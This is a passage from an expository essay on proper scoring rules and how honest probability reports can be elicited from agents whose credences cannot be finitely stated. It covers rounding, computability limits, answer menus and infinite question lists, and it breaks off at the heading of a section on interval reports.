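# Eliciting honest probability reports from agents whose beliefs cannot be finitely represented

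## Scoring rules and beliefs that no finite report can state

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade rain forecasts, economists use them to pay people for revealing what they believe, and forecasting websites use them to rank members. Under the rules in common use, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they actually hold. This assumes that they can state it, but some probabilities have endless digits, some can be worked out only through calculations that never finish, and some beliefs cannot be reduced to a single number.

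Suppose a machine will pick a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and a forecaster must type in the probability that the number's square will be less than one half. This happens when the number is less than 1/√2, so the forecaster's probability is 1/√2, or 0.70710678..., whose digits never end or settle into a repeating pattern. The forecaster can type only finitely many digits, so any probability they submit will differ from the one they believe.

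An agent's *credence* is the probability it assigns to an event in its own beliefs, and its *report* is the number it submits.

### How a scoring rule makes the truth the best report

Let p be the credence and q the report, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule is a function S(q, y) that assigns a number to each pair of report and outcome. Here the number is a loss, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, also use losses and remark that "loss function" would be the better name. Others, including Gneiting and Raftery (2005) in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the score as a reward, which only flips the sign.

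An agent with credence p who reports q expects to lose

p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

The rule is *proper* if, for every credence p, no report has a lower expected loss than q = p. It is *strictly proper* if q = p is the only report that reaches the minimum. (Usage varies a little. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, says "proper" for what most of the literature calls strictly proper.)

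Many natural-looking rules fail this test. Neyman imagines paying a friend for a weather forecast, with a payment equal to the probability the friend gave to the weather that occurs. The friend believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Reporting these probabilities honestly brings an expected payment of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. Reporting that sun is certain brings an expected payment of 0.7, so the friend expects to earn more by exaggerating.

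Other rules are proper without being strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of the zero–one loss, which depends only on whether the report falls on the correct side of one half. Under that rule, the forecaster with credence 1/√2 minimizes expected loss by reporting it truthfully, but 0.51 and 0.99 do just as well, so the report reveals only which side of one half the credence is on.

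The *Brier score* is strictly proper. For a yes-or-no event it is the squared difference between report and outcome, (q − y)². The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Its derivative with respect to q is −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(q − p). This is negative when q is below p, zero at q = p and positive above it, so the expected loss falls until the report reaches the credence and rises afterwards. Multiplying out the brackets gives the same result in a more informative form:

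expected loss = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) reflects the agent's own uncertainty about the event and is the same whatever the agent reports. The other term is the *misreporting loss*, the extra loss the agent expects from reporting something other than its credence. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) derives both terms as instances of a general pattern. For the forecaster with credence 1/√2, the first term is about 0.207, and reporting 0.9 would add about 0.037.

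The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability reported for what happened: −ln q if the event occurs and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. The expected loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and its derivative is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which equals (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The denominator is positive for every q strictly between 0 and 1, so once again the sign depends on q − p alone and the only minimum is at q = p. The ends of the scale need separate care, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An agent who reports 0 for an event that then happens suffers an infinite loss. The proof in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore confines reports to the open interval between 0 and 1. Readmitting the endpoints does no harm if 0 × ln 0 counts as 0. An agent with any doubt at all would expect an infinite loss from reporting certainty, and an agent with no doubt would lose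 nothing by it.

With more than two outcomes, the report is a list of probabilities q₁, q₂, ..., one for each outcome, that add up to one. The log score still looks only at the probability of the outcome that occurred. The Brier score becomes a sum over all the outcomes:

(q₁ − y₁)² + (q₂ − y₂)² + ...,

where yⱼ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the rest. The argument above goes through term by term: the expected loss is a fixed amount plus the sum of the squares (qⱼ − pⱼ)², which vanishes only when every reported probability matches its credence. This summed version is the original one. With two outcomes it comes to exactly twice (q − y)², a factor to watch for when comparing Brier scores from different places.

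Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, proposed his score for a practical reason. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that forecasters facing an arbitrary grading scheme could end up "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out what the scheme favours than to predict the weather. His score averages the sum of squared errors over a series of forecasts and runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome every time. In his worked example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in its modern sense in 1956.

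Strictly proper scoring rules are good at eliciting beliefs because exactly one report, the forecaster's actual credence, minimizes expected loss. If that credence is 1/√2, the forecaster can't report it as a finite decimal, because 1/√2 is irrational. Expected loss rises on either side of 1/√2, so for any finite decimal the forecaster enters, a longer one between it and 1/√2 has a lower expected loss. For example, 0.707 is better than 0.7, and 0.7071 is better still. If the forecaster can enter any finite number of digits, there is therefore no best report. If reports are limited to three decimal places, the best report is 0.707, which is not the forecaster's credence.

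### What the guarantee takes for granted

The derivations assume that the agent cares only about minimising expected loss, which may not be true of real forecasters. A risk-averse forecaster paid according to a Brier score has a reason to shade every report towards one half, because a report of one half earns the same payment whether or not the event happens. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* concludes that an experimenter has to know everything that drives an agent's attitude towards uncertainty before a proper scoring rule can elicit that agent's belief.

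They also assume that the report does not affect the outcome, since the differentiation held p fixed while q varied. If a published forecast that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, then p changes with q and the calculation no longer applies. The agent may even gain by pushing p towards 0 or 1, because the unavoidable part of the Brier loss, p(1 − p), approaches 0 at both extremes. Boutilier (2012) studies a related failure, in which someone bases a decision on the forecast and the expert has a stake in that decision. The expert then usually has an incentive to misreport. Boutilier's remedy is an extra payment that offsets the expert's interest, so that the total again behaves like an ordinary scoring rule.

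The forecaster with the random pointer has neither problem, since that forecaster wants only a low expected loss and cannot touch the machine. But the agent must also be able to find the point q = p and write it down. This condition is left implicit in the calculus, and it fails in this case.

### Beliefs that escape a finite statement

There are several ways for this condition to fail, and they leave the agent in quite different positions.

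| Kind of belief | Example | What the agent can do at any finite time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A computable number with endless digits | The chance that a random reading between 0 and 1 has a square below one half | Give a decimal with a guaranteed error, as small as anyone requests |
| A lower semicomputable value | The chance that a program written by coin tosses ever stops running | Give a floor that later work can only raise, with no way to tell how far it still has to go |
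| A limit computable value | The chance that the next symbol from a program written by coin tosses is a 1, given that its output so far is a 0 | Give the current guess, which may later move up or down, with no known error bound |
| Infinitely many questions at once | The chance of rain on each future day | Answer any finite number of them, or hand over a rule that generates the answers, if there is one |
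| A set of probabilities | The chance of drawing red from an urn of 100 balls, when the agent knows only that 60 to 80 are red | Describe the set, though no single number in it is the credence |

The word "computable" goes back to *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936), which described computable numbers as those whose decimals are "calculable by finite means". Under the modern definition, a number is computable if there is a program that takes any error margin and returns a fraction within that margin of the number. 1/√2 is computable, and so are nearly all the numbers that come up in everyday work. An agent with a computable credence always knows how good its approximation is.

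With a lower semicomputable value, the agent cannot tell how close its approximation is. Suppose a program is written by coin tosses, one for each binary digit until the program is complete, and the agent wants the probability that it eventually stops. The agent can run all possible programs side by side, a few steps of each at a time. Whenever a program of n digits stops, the agent adds 1/2ⁿ, the chance of tossing that exact program, to a running total. The total never falls, and it approaches the true probability. But a program that is still running after a million steps may stop at the next step or never, and no general method can tell which. If the total is 0.6, the agent knows that the probability is at least 0.6 but has no reliable way to tell how much is missing.

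Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe the same procedure for the universal predictor. This is an idealised forecaster that weighs every program that could have produced the data, and its probabilities can add up to less than one. Under their definition, a value is lower semicomputable if some program eventually confirms every true claim of the form "the value is greater than r", for any fraction r, while a false claim may never get an answer.

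Limit computable values often arise when an agent divides one rising total by another. To find the chance that a program's output continues with a 1 after an initial 0, the agent divides the probability that the output begins with 01 by the probability that it begins with 0. Suppose these totals are 0.10 and 0.20 so far, for a ratio of 0.5. A newly finished computation raises the denominator to 0.25, and the ratio drops to 0.4. Another adds 0.05 to both totals, and the ratio returns to 0.5. The ratio can therefore fall and rise even though neither total ever decreases. Leike and Hutter prove that these conditional probabilities are limit computable but not, in general, lower semicomputable. They compare the calculation to an "anytime algorithm", which a user can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. After a long enough run the answer is close to correct, but the user never learns whether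 the run has been long enough. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, also produces credences that settle only in the limit.

Every computable number is lower semicomputable, and every lower semicomputable number is limit computable. An ordinary computer can produce approximations that converge to a number only if that number is limit computable.

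A report must be a finite description that a scorer can use to compute a loss. For 1/√2, a form that accepted formulas would be enough, because the forecaster could just write "1/√2". A form that accepted programs would work for every computable number, because the scorer could run the program and compute the loss as precisely as anyone liked. Neither form would work for the next row of the table, "the chance that a program written by coin tosses ever stops". That phrase is a finite description once the programming language is fixed, but nobody can compute a score from it. If the agent handed over its program for computing the floor, the scorer could approach the loss but could not compute it to arbitrary precision.

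An agent may also be unable to fully report its beliefs about infinitely many questions, even if each answer is a short decimal. This happens when no finite rule generates the answers, or when the agent works out each answer separately and has had time for only some of them. Other beliefs about infinitely many events can be stated briefly. For example, "each toss is independent, with probability one half" fully describes a belief about an infinite series of fair coin tosses.

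A set of probabilities, usually called a *credal set*, may be easy to write down, as "60 to 80 out of 100" is, but it doesn't give the agent a single p to put into the formula for expected loss. A report of 0.7 on the urn has an expected Brier loss of 0.17 if 80 balls are red and 0.25 if 60 are, and the instruction to minimise expected loss does not determine which figure to use.

### Three things an honest report can mean

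"Honest" has more than one sense here, and ordinary usage does not distinguish them. In the strictest sense, an honest report states the forecaster's exact credence. Strict propriety guarantees honesty in this sense, but a forecaster whose credence cannot be finitely represented has no way to type such a report.

A looser standard asks for a number within a stated tolerance of the credence. A forecaster who reports 0.71 with a tolerance of 0.005 meets this standard, since the error is about 0.003. To promise a tolerance in good faith, an agent needs a bound on its own error, which is available for any computable number but not for the coin-toss program. If an agent reports 0.6 with a tolerance of 0.05 for that program, further computation may show that the report was wrong by raising the lower bound above 0.65, but no general method can certify a correct report.

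The most permissive standard is that the agent report its best current estimate. This is attractive because any agent that can calculate at all can report something, but the standard is imprecise. The report depends on when the agent stopped calculating, so two agents whose estimates would eventually agree can honestly give different numbers today. "Best" also needs a definition. An agent whose floor is 0.6 knows that the true value is at least 0.6 and may well be higher, so 0.6 is not obviously its best estimate.

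Weather forecasters have a related idea called "consistency", which means that a forecast matches the forecaster's own best judgement. Brooks and Doswell (1996), summarising earlier work by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, list it as one of three ways a forecast can be good. They observe that it is the only one entirely under the forecaster's control, and that other people can hardly check it. Other people can, however, check calibration over many forecasts.

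Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Gneiting and Raftery point out that it is a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes. A forecaster can therefore report every credence honestly and still be badly calibrated.

There are three main views on what to ask of an agent that cannot state its credence exactly. The first is that a rounded number is enough, because a small error worsens the score only slightly. The second is that the agent should report an interval or a set, to show how much the report leaves unspecified. The third is that the questioner should score a long run of forecasts together rather than rely on any single report, so early estimates may be rough as long as later ones improve.

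## The view that a rounded number is enough

An agent that cannot write out its credence in full can often write down a number close to it. Some argue that this number is enough because the agent loses almost nothing by rounding.

Under the Brier score, a forecaster with credence p who reports q adds (q − p)² to their expected loss. For the forecaster with credence 1/√2, a report of 0.70 is off by about 0.007 and adds about 0.00005, while a report of 0.71 is closer and adds about 0.000008. Even an exact report has an expected loss of about 0.207 because the event is uncertain, so reporting 0.70 raises the expected loss by only about one part in four thousand. Rounding to the nearest two-place decimal never adds more than 0.000025, and each further decimal place divides that maximum by a hundred.

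Losses this small disappear in a forecaster's record. Suppose two forecasters both hold the credence 1/√2 about a long series of independent events that really do have that chance. One reports 0.70 every time and the other reports the credence to twenty places. On a single event the gap between their losses averages 0.00005, but it depends on the outcome and has a standard deviation of about 0.0065. It takes about 16,000 events before the expected gap in their totals is as large as one standard deviation of luck. (Whether the finer reports of real forecasters carry extra information is a separate, empirical question.)

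### Small errors under the log score

Under the log score, the misreporting loss is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Statisticians call this quantity the relative entropy. It looks nothing like a square, but for small errors it behaves like one. The expected log loss has slope (q − p)/(q(1 − q)) at the report q. Close to p the denominator barely changes, so the slope is about (q − p)/(p(1 − p)), and adding up the slope from p to q gives

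misreporting loss ≈ (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)).

For the credence 1/√2 and the report 0.70, both the exact formula and the approximation give about 0.00012.

The factor 1/(2p(1 − p)) is 2 when the credence is 0.5 and about 50 when it is 0.01, so the same rounding error adds more log loss near the ends of the scale. To keep the extra loss below 0.0001, an agent with credence 0.5 can be off by 0.007, while an agent with credence 0.01 can be off by only about 0.0014.

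The approximation fails when the error is large compared with the distance to 0 or 1. Suppose an agent with credence 0.001 reports 0.01. The extra Brier loss is 0.000081, which hardly matters. The extra log loss is 0.0067, almost as much as the 0.0079 that the agent would expect to lose by reporting 0.001. Under the log score, a rounded number is therefore enough only if the rounding is finer for events that the agent considers very likely or very unlikely.

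### Every proper rule as a bundle of decisions

The Brier and log scores are only two of infinitely many proper scoring rules, and a defence of rounding should not depend on choosing a convenient one. In 1989 Mark Schervish proved, under mild technical conditions, that every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted combination of simple decisions. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) restate the theorem in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* and derive a consequence for rounding.

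A farmer can pay t to cover a crop against frost, and loses 1 if an uncovered crop freezes. Covering the crop wastes t if no frost comes. Leaving it uncovered when frost comes loses 1 but saves t, so that mistake costs 1 − t. If the farmer has credence p in frost, the expected waste is (1 − p)t from covering the crop and p(1 − t) from leaving it uncovered. Covering is therefore better exactly when t is less than p.

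Now let many farmers, each with a different t, act on one forecaster's report q. Everyone whose t is below q covers the crop and everyone else does not. Let w(t) be the weight of the farmers at threshold t, and charge the forecaster for all the waste:

S(q, 1) = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, with t running from q to 1,

S(q, 0) = ∫ t w(t) dt, with t running from 0 to q.

Every proper rule has this form, up to a constant for each outcome, if we also allow single thresholds to have positive weight. The rule is strictly proper if and only if every interval of thresholds has positive weight. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, with a loss of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. The weight 1/(t(1 − t)) gives the log score, with losses of −ln q and −ln(1 − q) respectively. The zero–one loss puts all its weight on the threshold one half, so it scores reports of 0.51 and 0.99 identically.

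If the forecaster's credence is p and the report is q, the only farmers who act wrongly, by the forecaster's own lights, are those with thresholds between q and p. Each of them expects to lose |p − t| by it. The misreporting loss is therefore

∫ |p − t| w(t) dt, with t running between q and p.

Moving the report further from the credence in the same direction adds thresholds and removes none. It follows that, under any strictly proper rule, the expected loss keeps rising as the report moves away from the credence on either side, a lemma that Schervish and colleagues use throughout their paper. An agent that adds correct digits to a truncated decimal, going from 0.7 to 0.70 to 0.707, therefore never increases its expected loss under any such rule. The lemma does not rank two reports on opposite sides of the credence, because that ranking depends on the weights.

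The formula also explains why rounding does little harm. A rounded report leads to wrong decisions only when the threshold lies within the rounding error of the credence, and in those cases the two options have nearly equal expected value. A farmer with t = 0.703 who acts on a report of 0.70 rather than 1/√2 will leave the crop bare when covering it is better, an expected loss of about 0.004 of a crop.

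An exception arises when a forecast is used for a large decision that depends on a single threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.705 and the stake is 1,000. Reporting 0.70 instead of 1/√2 then produces an expected loss of about 2.1, because the loss is proportional to the rounding error rather than to its square. Someone facing such a decision would do better to ask whether the credence is above or below 0.705 than to ask for two decimal places.

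### An instruction that nobody can carry out

The first difficulty for this view is that if the forecaster may enter any finite decimal, a credence such as 1/√2, or even 1/3, has no best report. The forecaster then cannot follow the instruction "Report whatever minimises your expected loss", even with unlimited time and perfect knowledge of its own credence.

The natural repair is to accept a report that is close enough to the agent's credence. For any ε > 0, some finite decimal has a misreporting loss below ε, and under the Brier score the loss is at most ε for every report within √ε of the credence. The agent can then stop at the first decimal that keeps the loss within ε. But someone has to choose ε, and strict propriety gives no reason to prefer one value to another. The effort of working out more digits might justify a choice. Alternatively, the questioner can fix the number of decimal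 places. Every credence then has a best report, but the agent may be unable to find it.

### Ties that no program can settle

Rounding 1/√2 to two decimal places is easy. The midpoint between 0.70 and 0.71 is 0.705, and a short calculation shows that 1/√2 is larger, so it rounds to 0.71.

Suppose instead that an agent's calculation keeps yielding the approximation 0.705, each time with a guaranteed error bound, and that the bounds shrink towards zero. If the credence is exactly 0.705, the agent may never find out, because at every stage the approximations also fit slightly lower and slightly higher credences. Say the agent stops at some point and reports 0.71. A credence slightly below 0.705 could have produced the same approximations up to that point, and so the same report, although 0.70 would have been nearer. Stopping with 0.70 fails in the same way for credences slightly above 0.705.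 Accepting both answers at exactly 0.705 doesn't help, because the mistakes occur at credences close to it. So a general program for rounding must either make mistakes or sometimes run for ever.

This is a case of a general theorem in computable analysis, which studies calculation with numbers that a program can access only through approximations. *Computing over the Reals* (Braverman and Cook, 2008) explains that such a program can compute only continuous functions, whose values do not jump. Rounding is not continuous because it jumps at every tie. *Semantics, Logic, and Verification of Exact Real Computation* (Brauße, Collins and colleagues, 2016) builds the same limit into a programming language for real numbers, where the test "x > y" returns an answer when the two numbers differ and never returns when they are equal.

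Alan Turing encountered this problem within a year of defining computable numbers by their digits. In a short 1937 sequel, *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem. A Correction*, he considered numbers specified by ever tighter upper and lower bounds instead, and proved that no general method converts such bounds into digits.

The proof assigns a number to an arbitrary machine. The number is 1/2 if the machine never prints a 0, and 1/2 − 1/2^(m+3) if it first prints a 0 at step m. Running the machine for a while gives good bounds on this number, because a 0 that appears late lowers it only a little. But the number's first binary digit is 0 if the machine ever prints a 0, and 1 if it never does. A general method for finding that digit would therefore determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0, and Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this. The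 same argument applies to rounding to two decimal places if 1/2 is replaced with 0.705, which is halfway between 0.70 and 0.71.

The result applies to general methods, not to individual numbers. *Computability and analysis* (2012) explains that for each single number, some program produces the right digits. If the number has a finite binary expansion, a program can just print it, and if it doesn't, computing closer approximations eventually settles each digit. But an agent may not know which case applies. Turing's example was Euler's constant, which is about 0.577. In 1937 he could prove that some machine computes its digits but could not describe one, because nobody knew whether the constant was a fraction with a power of two as its denominator.

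Digits are also awkward for the calculations that lead up to a report. *Admissibly Represented Spaces and Qcb-Spaces* (2020) gives a short proof that no program can multiply by 3 if it reads and writes ordinary decimals, and traces the observation to Turing. For example, suppose an event can happen in three equally likely, mutually exclusive ways, and an agent is reading off the chance of each as 0.2333.... The total is close to 0.7. If the agent writes 6 as the first digit of the total, a later 4 in the input would make that digit wrong, and if it writes 7, a later 2 would. The agent can't safely write either digit as long as the 3s continue.

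### A number within one hundredth

The elicitor can avoid this problem by asking for any two-place decimal within 0.01 of the credence, instead of the nearest one. An agent with a computable credence can always provide this. It first calculates a fraction guaranteed to lie within 0.005 of the credence, then rounds that fraction to two places. The rounding is ordinary arithmetic because the fraction is known exactly, and it adds an error of at most 0.005. The total error is at most 0.01, so the extra Brier loss is at most 0.0001.

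A more accurate first step reduces the loss further. If the fraction lies within 0.0001 of the credence, the total error is at most 0.0051 and the extra Brier loss is at most about 0.000026, compared with 0.000025 for perfect rounding. Exact rounding is provably impossible, but this adds almost nothing to the agent's Brier loss.

The method works because the acceptable answers overlap. Any credence between 0.70 and 0.71 permits either report, so the agent never has to settle a tie. Hyun, Thies and Ziegler (2026), in *Algorithmic Cost in Exact Real Computation*, apply the same idea to whole numbers, letting a program return any integer within 1 of its input. They analyse two such programs, one whose running time grows with the size of the input and a faster one whose running time grows only with the input's number of digits. Turing proposed a similar fix in 1937, a way of writing real numbers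 in which several sequences of figures can stand for the same number. He credited the underlying idea of overlapping intervals to the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

When answers overlap, an agent's credence alone does not determine its report. Two agents with a credence of 0.705 may approximate it differently, so that one reports 0.70 and the other 0.71, and both have done what the questioner asked. The questioner should therefore not treat a difference of one grid step as a difference of opinion. An agent that has only a lower bound on its credence cannot use this method, or any other that requires it to guarantee a tolerance.

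### Fixed menus of answers

Many questioners don't accept decimals. A survey may offer five boxes, and a forecasting website may accept only whole percentages. The agent then has a finite number of options, so at least one of them must minimize its expected loss, and it always has a best choice.

A graph with the credence p on the horizontal axis and expected loss on the vertical axis shows which item the agent picks at each credence. Each item q on the menu gives a straight line, because its expected loss, p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0), is linear in p. The agent picks the item whose line is lowest at the agent's credence. Under the Brier score, the line for q touches the curve p(1 − p) at p = q and lies above it everywhere else, and the gap between them is the misreporting loss. Because the line is tangent to the curve, this gap stays small near p = q, so small errors add little loss.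 With 101 lines, one for each whole percentage, the lowest line is never more than 0.000025 above the curve.

Because the expected-loss lines are straight, each item on the menu has the lowest expected loss over a single interval of credences. Some sensible-looking menus therefore cannot work under any system of payments. Suppose a form has two boxes, "fairly sure either way" for credences below 0.25 or above 0.75, and "unsure" for everything between. If the form works, "fairly sure" has the lower expected loss at credences of 0.1 and 0.9. But each box's expected loss at 0.5 is the average of its expected losses at 0.1 and 0.9, so "fairly sure" also has the lower expected loss at 0.5, where the honest answer is "unsure". Splitting the first box into "fairly sure it will happen" and "fairly sure it won't" solves the problem, since each box then covers one interval.

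For events with more than two outcomes, the corresponding condition comes from geometry. Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017), in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, use an example with three kinds of weather: sun, rain and snow. A belief about tomorrow is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty of each. A menu divides the triangle into cells, with one cell of beliefs for each answer. Payments that make every agent choose the intended answer exist exactly when the cells form a *power diagram*. This means that one can give each answer i a location sᵢ and a weight wᵢ so that its cell consists of the points x for which

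‖x − sᵢ‖² − wᵢ²

is at least as small as for any other answer, where ‖x − sᵢ‖ is the distance from x to sᵢ. With equal weights, every belief goes to the nearest location. A larger weight lets an answer claim beliefs from further away.

The formula comes from the same straight lines. Multiplying out the squared distance gives a term ‖x‖² that is identical for every answer and so drops out of the comparison. The rest is linear in x, as an expected loss is. A payment of 1 for naming the weather that occurs makes the agent name the weather it considers most likely, and the three resulting cells form a power diagram. Borgwardt and Frongillo also show a division of the triangle that no payments can support because it is not a power diagram. They give a linear program, a standard and fast calculation, that tests any proposed division. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations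 Via Convex Analysis*, credit the original theorem to Lambert and Shoham in 2009 and extend it to private information other than probabilities.

If a designer starts from a strictly proper rule and offers only some of its reports, the beliefs that lead agents to choose each report always form a cell of a power diagram. Under the Brier score, the loss from misreporting is the squared distance between the report and the belief, so every agent picks the available report closest to its belief. Under other rules, the boundaries between cells fall elsewhere.

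Suppose that a menu contains 0.90 and 0.99, and that the agent's credence is 0.95. The two reports lie on opposite sides of the credence, so the monotonicity lemma cannot rank them. The misreporting losses are:

| Report | Extra Brier loss | Extra log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.017 |
| 0.99 | 0.0016 | 0.041 |

Under the Brier score, an agent that gives an event a 95% chance should report 0.99 rather than 0.90, because 0.99 is closer to 0.95. Under the log score it should report 0.90, because if the event doesn't happen, a report of 0.99 loses about 4.6 and a report of 0.90 loses only about 2.3.

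The decisions with different thresholds show where each boundary falls. An agent is indifferent between two reports when its credence equals the average threshold between them, weighted by w(t). The Brier weight is constant, so the boundary is the midpoint, 0.945. The log weight grows towards 1 and pulls the boundary up. Setting the two expected log losses equal gives

p ln(0.99/0.90) = (1 − p) ln(0.10/0.01),

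and so p is about 0.960.

If honesty means picking the closest number on the menu, an agent with a credence between 0.945 and 0.960 should answer 0.99, but under the log score that answer has a higher expected loss than 0.90. Anyone reading the answers also needs to know which scoring rule the agent faced, because 0.90 covers a wider range of credences under the log score than under the Brier score. On a fine grid, the conflict between honesty and the log score nearly vanishes in the middle of the scale. Between 0.70 and 0.71, for example, the log score's boundary is about 0.70502, and the midpoint is 0.705.

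### Rounding to zero

A finer grid doesn't remove the conflict between the Brier and log scores at the ends of the scale. On a menu of whole percentages, an agent with credence 0.999 should report 1.00 under the Brier score, because that is the closest option. Under the log score it should report 0.99, because the loss from a report of 1.00 is infinite if the event doesn't happen. The same is true for any credence between 0.999 and 1, as long as it is not exactly 1.

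The thresholds explain why the loss has no ceiling. A report of zero directs every farmer to leave the crop bare, including those who could cover it at very little cost. The log score's weight, 1/(t(1 − t)), counts these farmers so heavily that their combined waste is infinite if frost comes. The loss for an event that happens is 4.6 after a report of one in a hundred, 6.9 after one in a thousand and 13.8 after one in a million, and it keeps growing as the report approaches zero. Frongillo and Kash allow infinite scores in their theory essentially to accommodate the log score.

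Under the log score, a questioner who accepts rounded numbers has to rule out reports of 0 and 1. Otherwise, a forecaster whose credence is 0.003 but who has only two decimal places would report 0.00 and receive an infinite penalty if the event occurred. A defender of the log score can reply that a forecaster who reports zero has in effect invited the reader to bet any amount against the event, and so deserves the penalty. That is fair only if the forecaster means zero. An agent that uses the method described on the previous pages can report 0.01 whenever its result would be 0.00, and it will still be within 0.01 of its credence. If the credence is zero, this substitution adds about 0.01 to the log loss.

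### Scoring an infinite list of questions

An agent may have a credence about rain for every future day. Adding up the Brier losses for all the days does not give it a reason to report those credences honestly. If the agent thinks each day has an even chance of rain, it expects to lose 0.25 a day by reporting 0.5 and 0.29 a day by reporting 0.3, but both totals are infinite.

Schervish and colleagues, building on the earlier *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), take a bounded strictly proper rule for each question and scale the rule for question i so that its loss never exceeds 1/2^i. For rain, this means multiplying the Brier loss for day 1 by 1/2, for day 2 by 1/4, for day 3 by 1/8 and so on. The total loss never exceeds 1, and it is strictly proper because its expected value is the sum of the expected losses for each day. The agent minimises that sum only by minimising every term,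 which means reporting its credence for every day. This method cannot use the log score unmodified, because scaling cannot keep an unbounded loss below a fixed limit.

The proof assumes that the agent's beliefs are *countably additive*, meaning that for any infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens equals the sum of their separate probabilities.

Rounding works here too. Suppose the agent reports a number within 0.01 of its credence for each of the first twelve days and adds "one half for every later day". Rounding the first twelve answers lowers the score by at most 0.0001 in total. The answer for the later days can be off by as much as one half on each day, but those days have a total weight of only 1/4096, so it lowers the score by at most about 0.00006. The agent can therefore come within 0.0002 of the best possible score on infinitely many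 questions with a short report.

However, the thirtieth day carries a weight of only about one billionth, so an agent with any other use for its time will ignore it. The weights need not halve at each step, because the theorem makes honesty uniquely best under any positive weights with a finite total. If question i has weight 1/(i(i + 1)), for example, the thirtieth day gets 1/930. But weights with a finite total must shrink towards zero, so under every scheme of this kind the agent has almost no reason to take care over questions far down the list.

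With the weighted sum, a questioner can also elicit an entire distribution over a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature. For every fraction r, the questioner asks how probable it is that the temperature will be at most r degrees. There are infinitely many fractions, but the questioner can list them and give each a weight. If the agent's belief is countably additive, the answers determine the probability of every range of temperatures.

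### Beliefs that no score can tell apart

Some philosophers and statisticians, including Bruno de Finetti, have thought countable additivity too strong. They require only *finite additivity*, under which probabilities must add up for any finite number of events that exclude one another. Under finite additivity, an agent can believe that someone picked a whole number and that every number was equally likely. Each number then has probability zero, although the probability of picking some whole number is one. Countable additivity rules this belief out, because infinitely many zeros add up to zero rather than one.

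Finite additivity makes the list of questions less informative. Schervish and colleagues describe an agent with beliefs about a number between 0 and 1. The agent gives probability x to the number being at most x for every x below 0.5, but probability 0.6 to its being at most 0.5. If the agent is countably additive, the extra 0.1 must belong to the exact value 0.5. A finitely additive agent can instead place some or all of it just below 0.5, within every interval leading up to 0.5 but not at any particular point. Both agents give the same answers to every question of the form "Is it at most r?" Schervish and colleagues propose a second round of questions about values strictly below each jump, though the questioner may have to finish the infinite first round to learn where the jumps are.

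The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2021) has shown that cleverer questions will not solve the problem in general. He considers any infinite set of possible situations and lets an agent hold any finitely additive belief about all of its subsets. A scoring rule assigns each forecast a list of losses, one for each situation. He proves the result by comparing the number of possible forecasts with the number of possible lists.

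Suppose the situations are the whole numbers. Then there are as many possible lists of losses, with one loss for each situation, as there are real numbers. Pruss counts only the *maximally opinionated* forecasts, which give every event a probability of either 0 or 1. There are as many of these as there are sets of real numbers, and Georg Cantor proved that sets of real numbers outnumber real numbers. So at least two different forecasts must receive the same loss in every situation, even though one gives some event probability 1 and the other gives it probability 0. An agent that believes one of them would receive the same loss by reporting the other, so no scoring rule is strictly proper for all these beliefs. The argument works for every infinite set of situations and does not assume that the rule is continuous, or even proper.

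Pruss draws two possible morals: to require countable additivity when there are infinitely many possibilities, and to be a little suspicious of philosophical arguments that rest on strict propriety, even in finite cases. Requiring countable additivity does not always help. In *Strictly proper scoring rules in an infinite context*, Pruss (2023) reports that some very large spaces, such as one with a separate coin toss for every real number, have no strictly proper rules even for countably additive beliefs. A usable score on that space can depend on only countably many of the tosses, so there are again too few scores to give each possible set of beliefs its own. Pruss also shows in the same paper that replacing numerical scores with values from some other ordered scale does not restore strict propriety.

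These theorems count against the idea that an ideal questioner could always elicit a complete belief, but they are a much weaker objection to rounded reports. The number of opinionated forecasts depends on the Axiom of Choice, which guarantees that certain objects exist without giving a way to construct them. Without the axiom, an infinite space might have no opinionated forecasts except those that put all their probability on a single situation. An agent that reports in finite text also has only as many possible reports as there are whole numbers, which is far fewer than the number of available scores. Most of the beliefs that no scoring rule can elicit are ones that no agent could write down.

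## The view that the report should be an interval or a set

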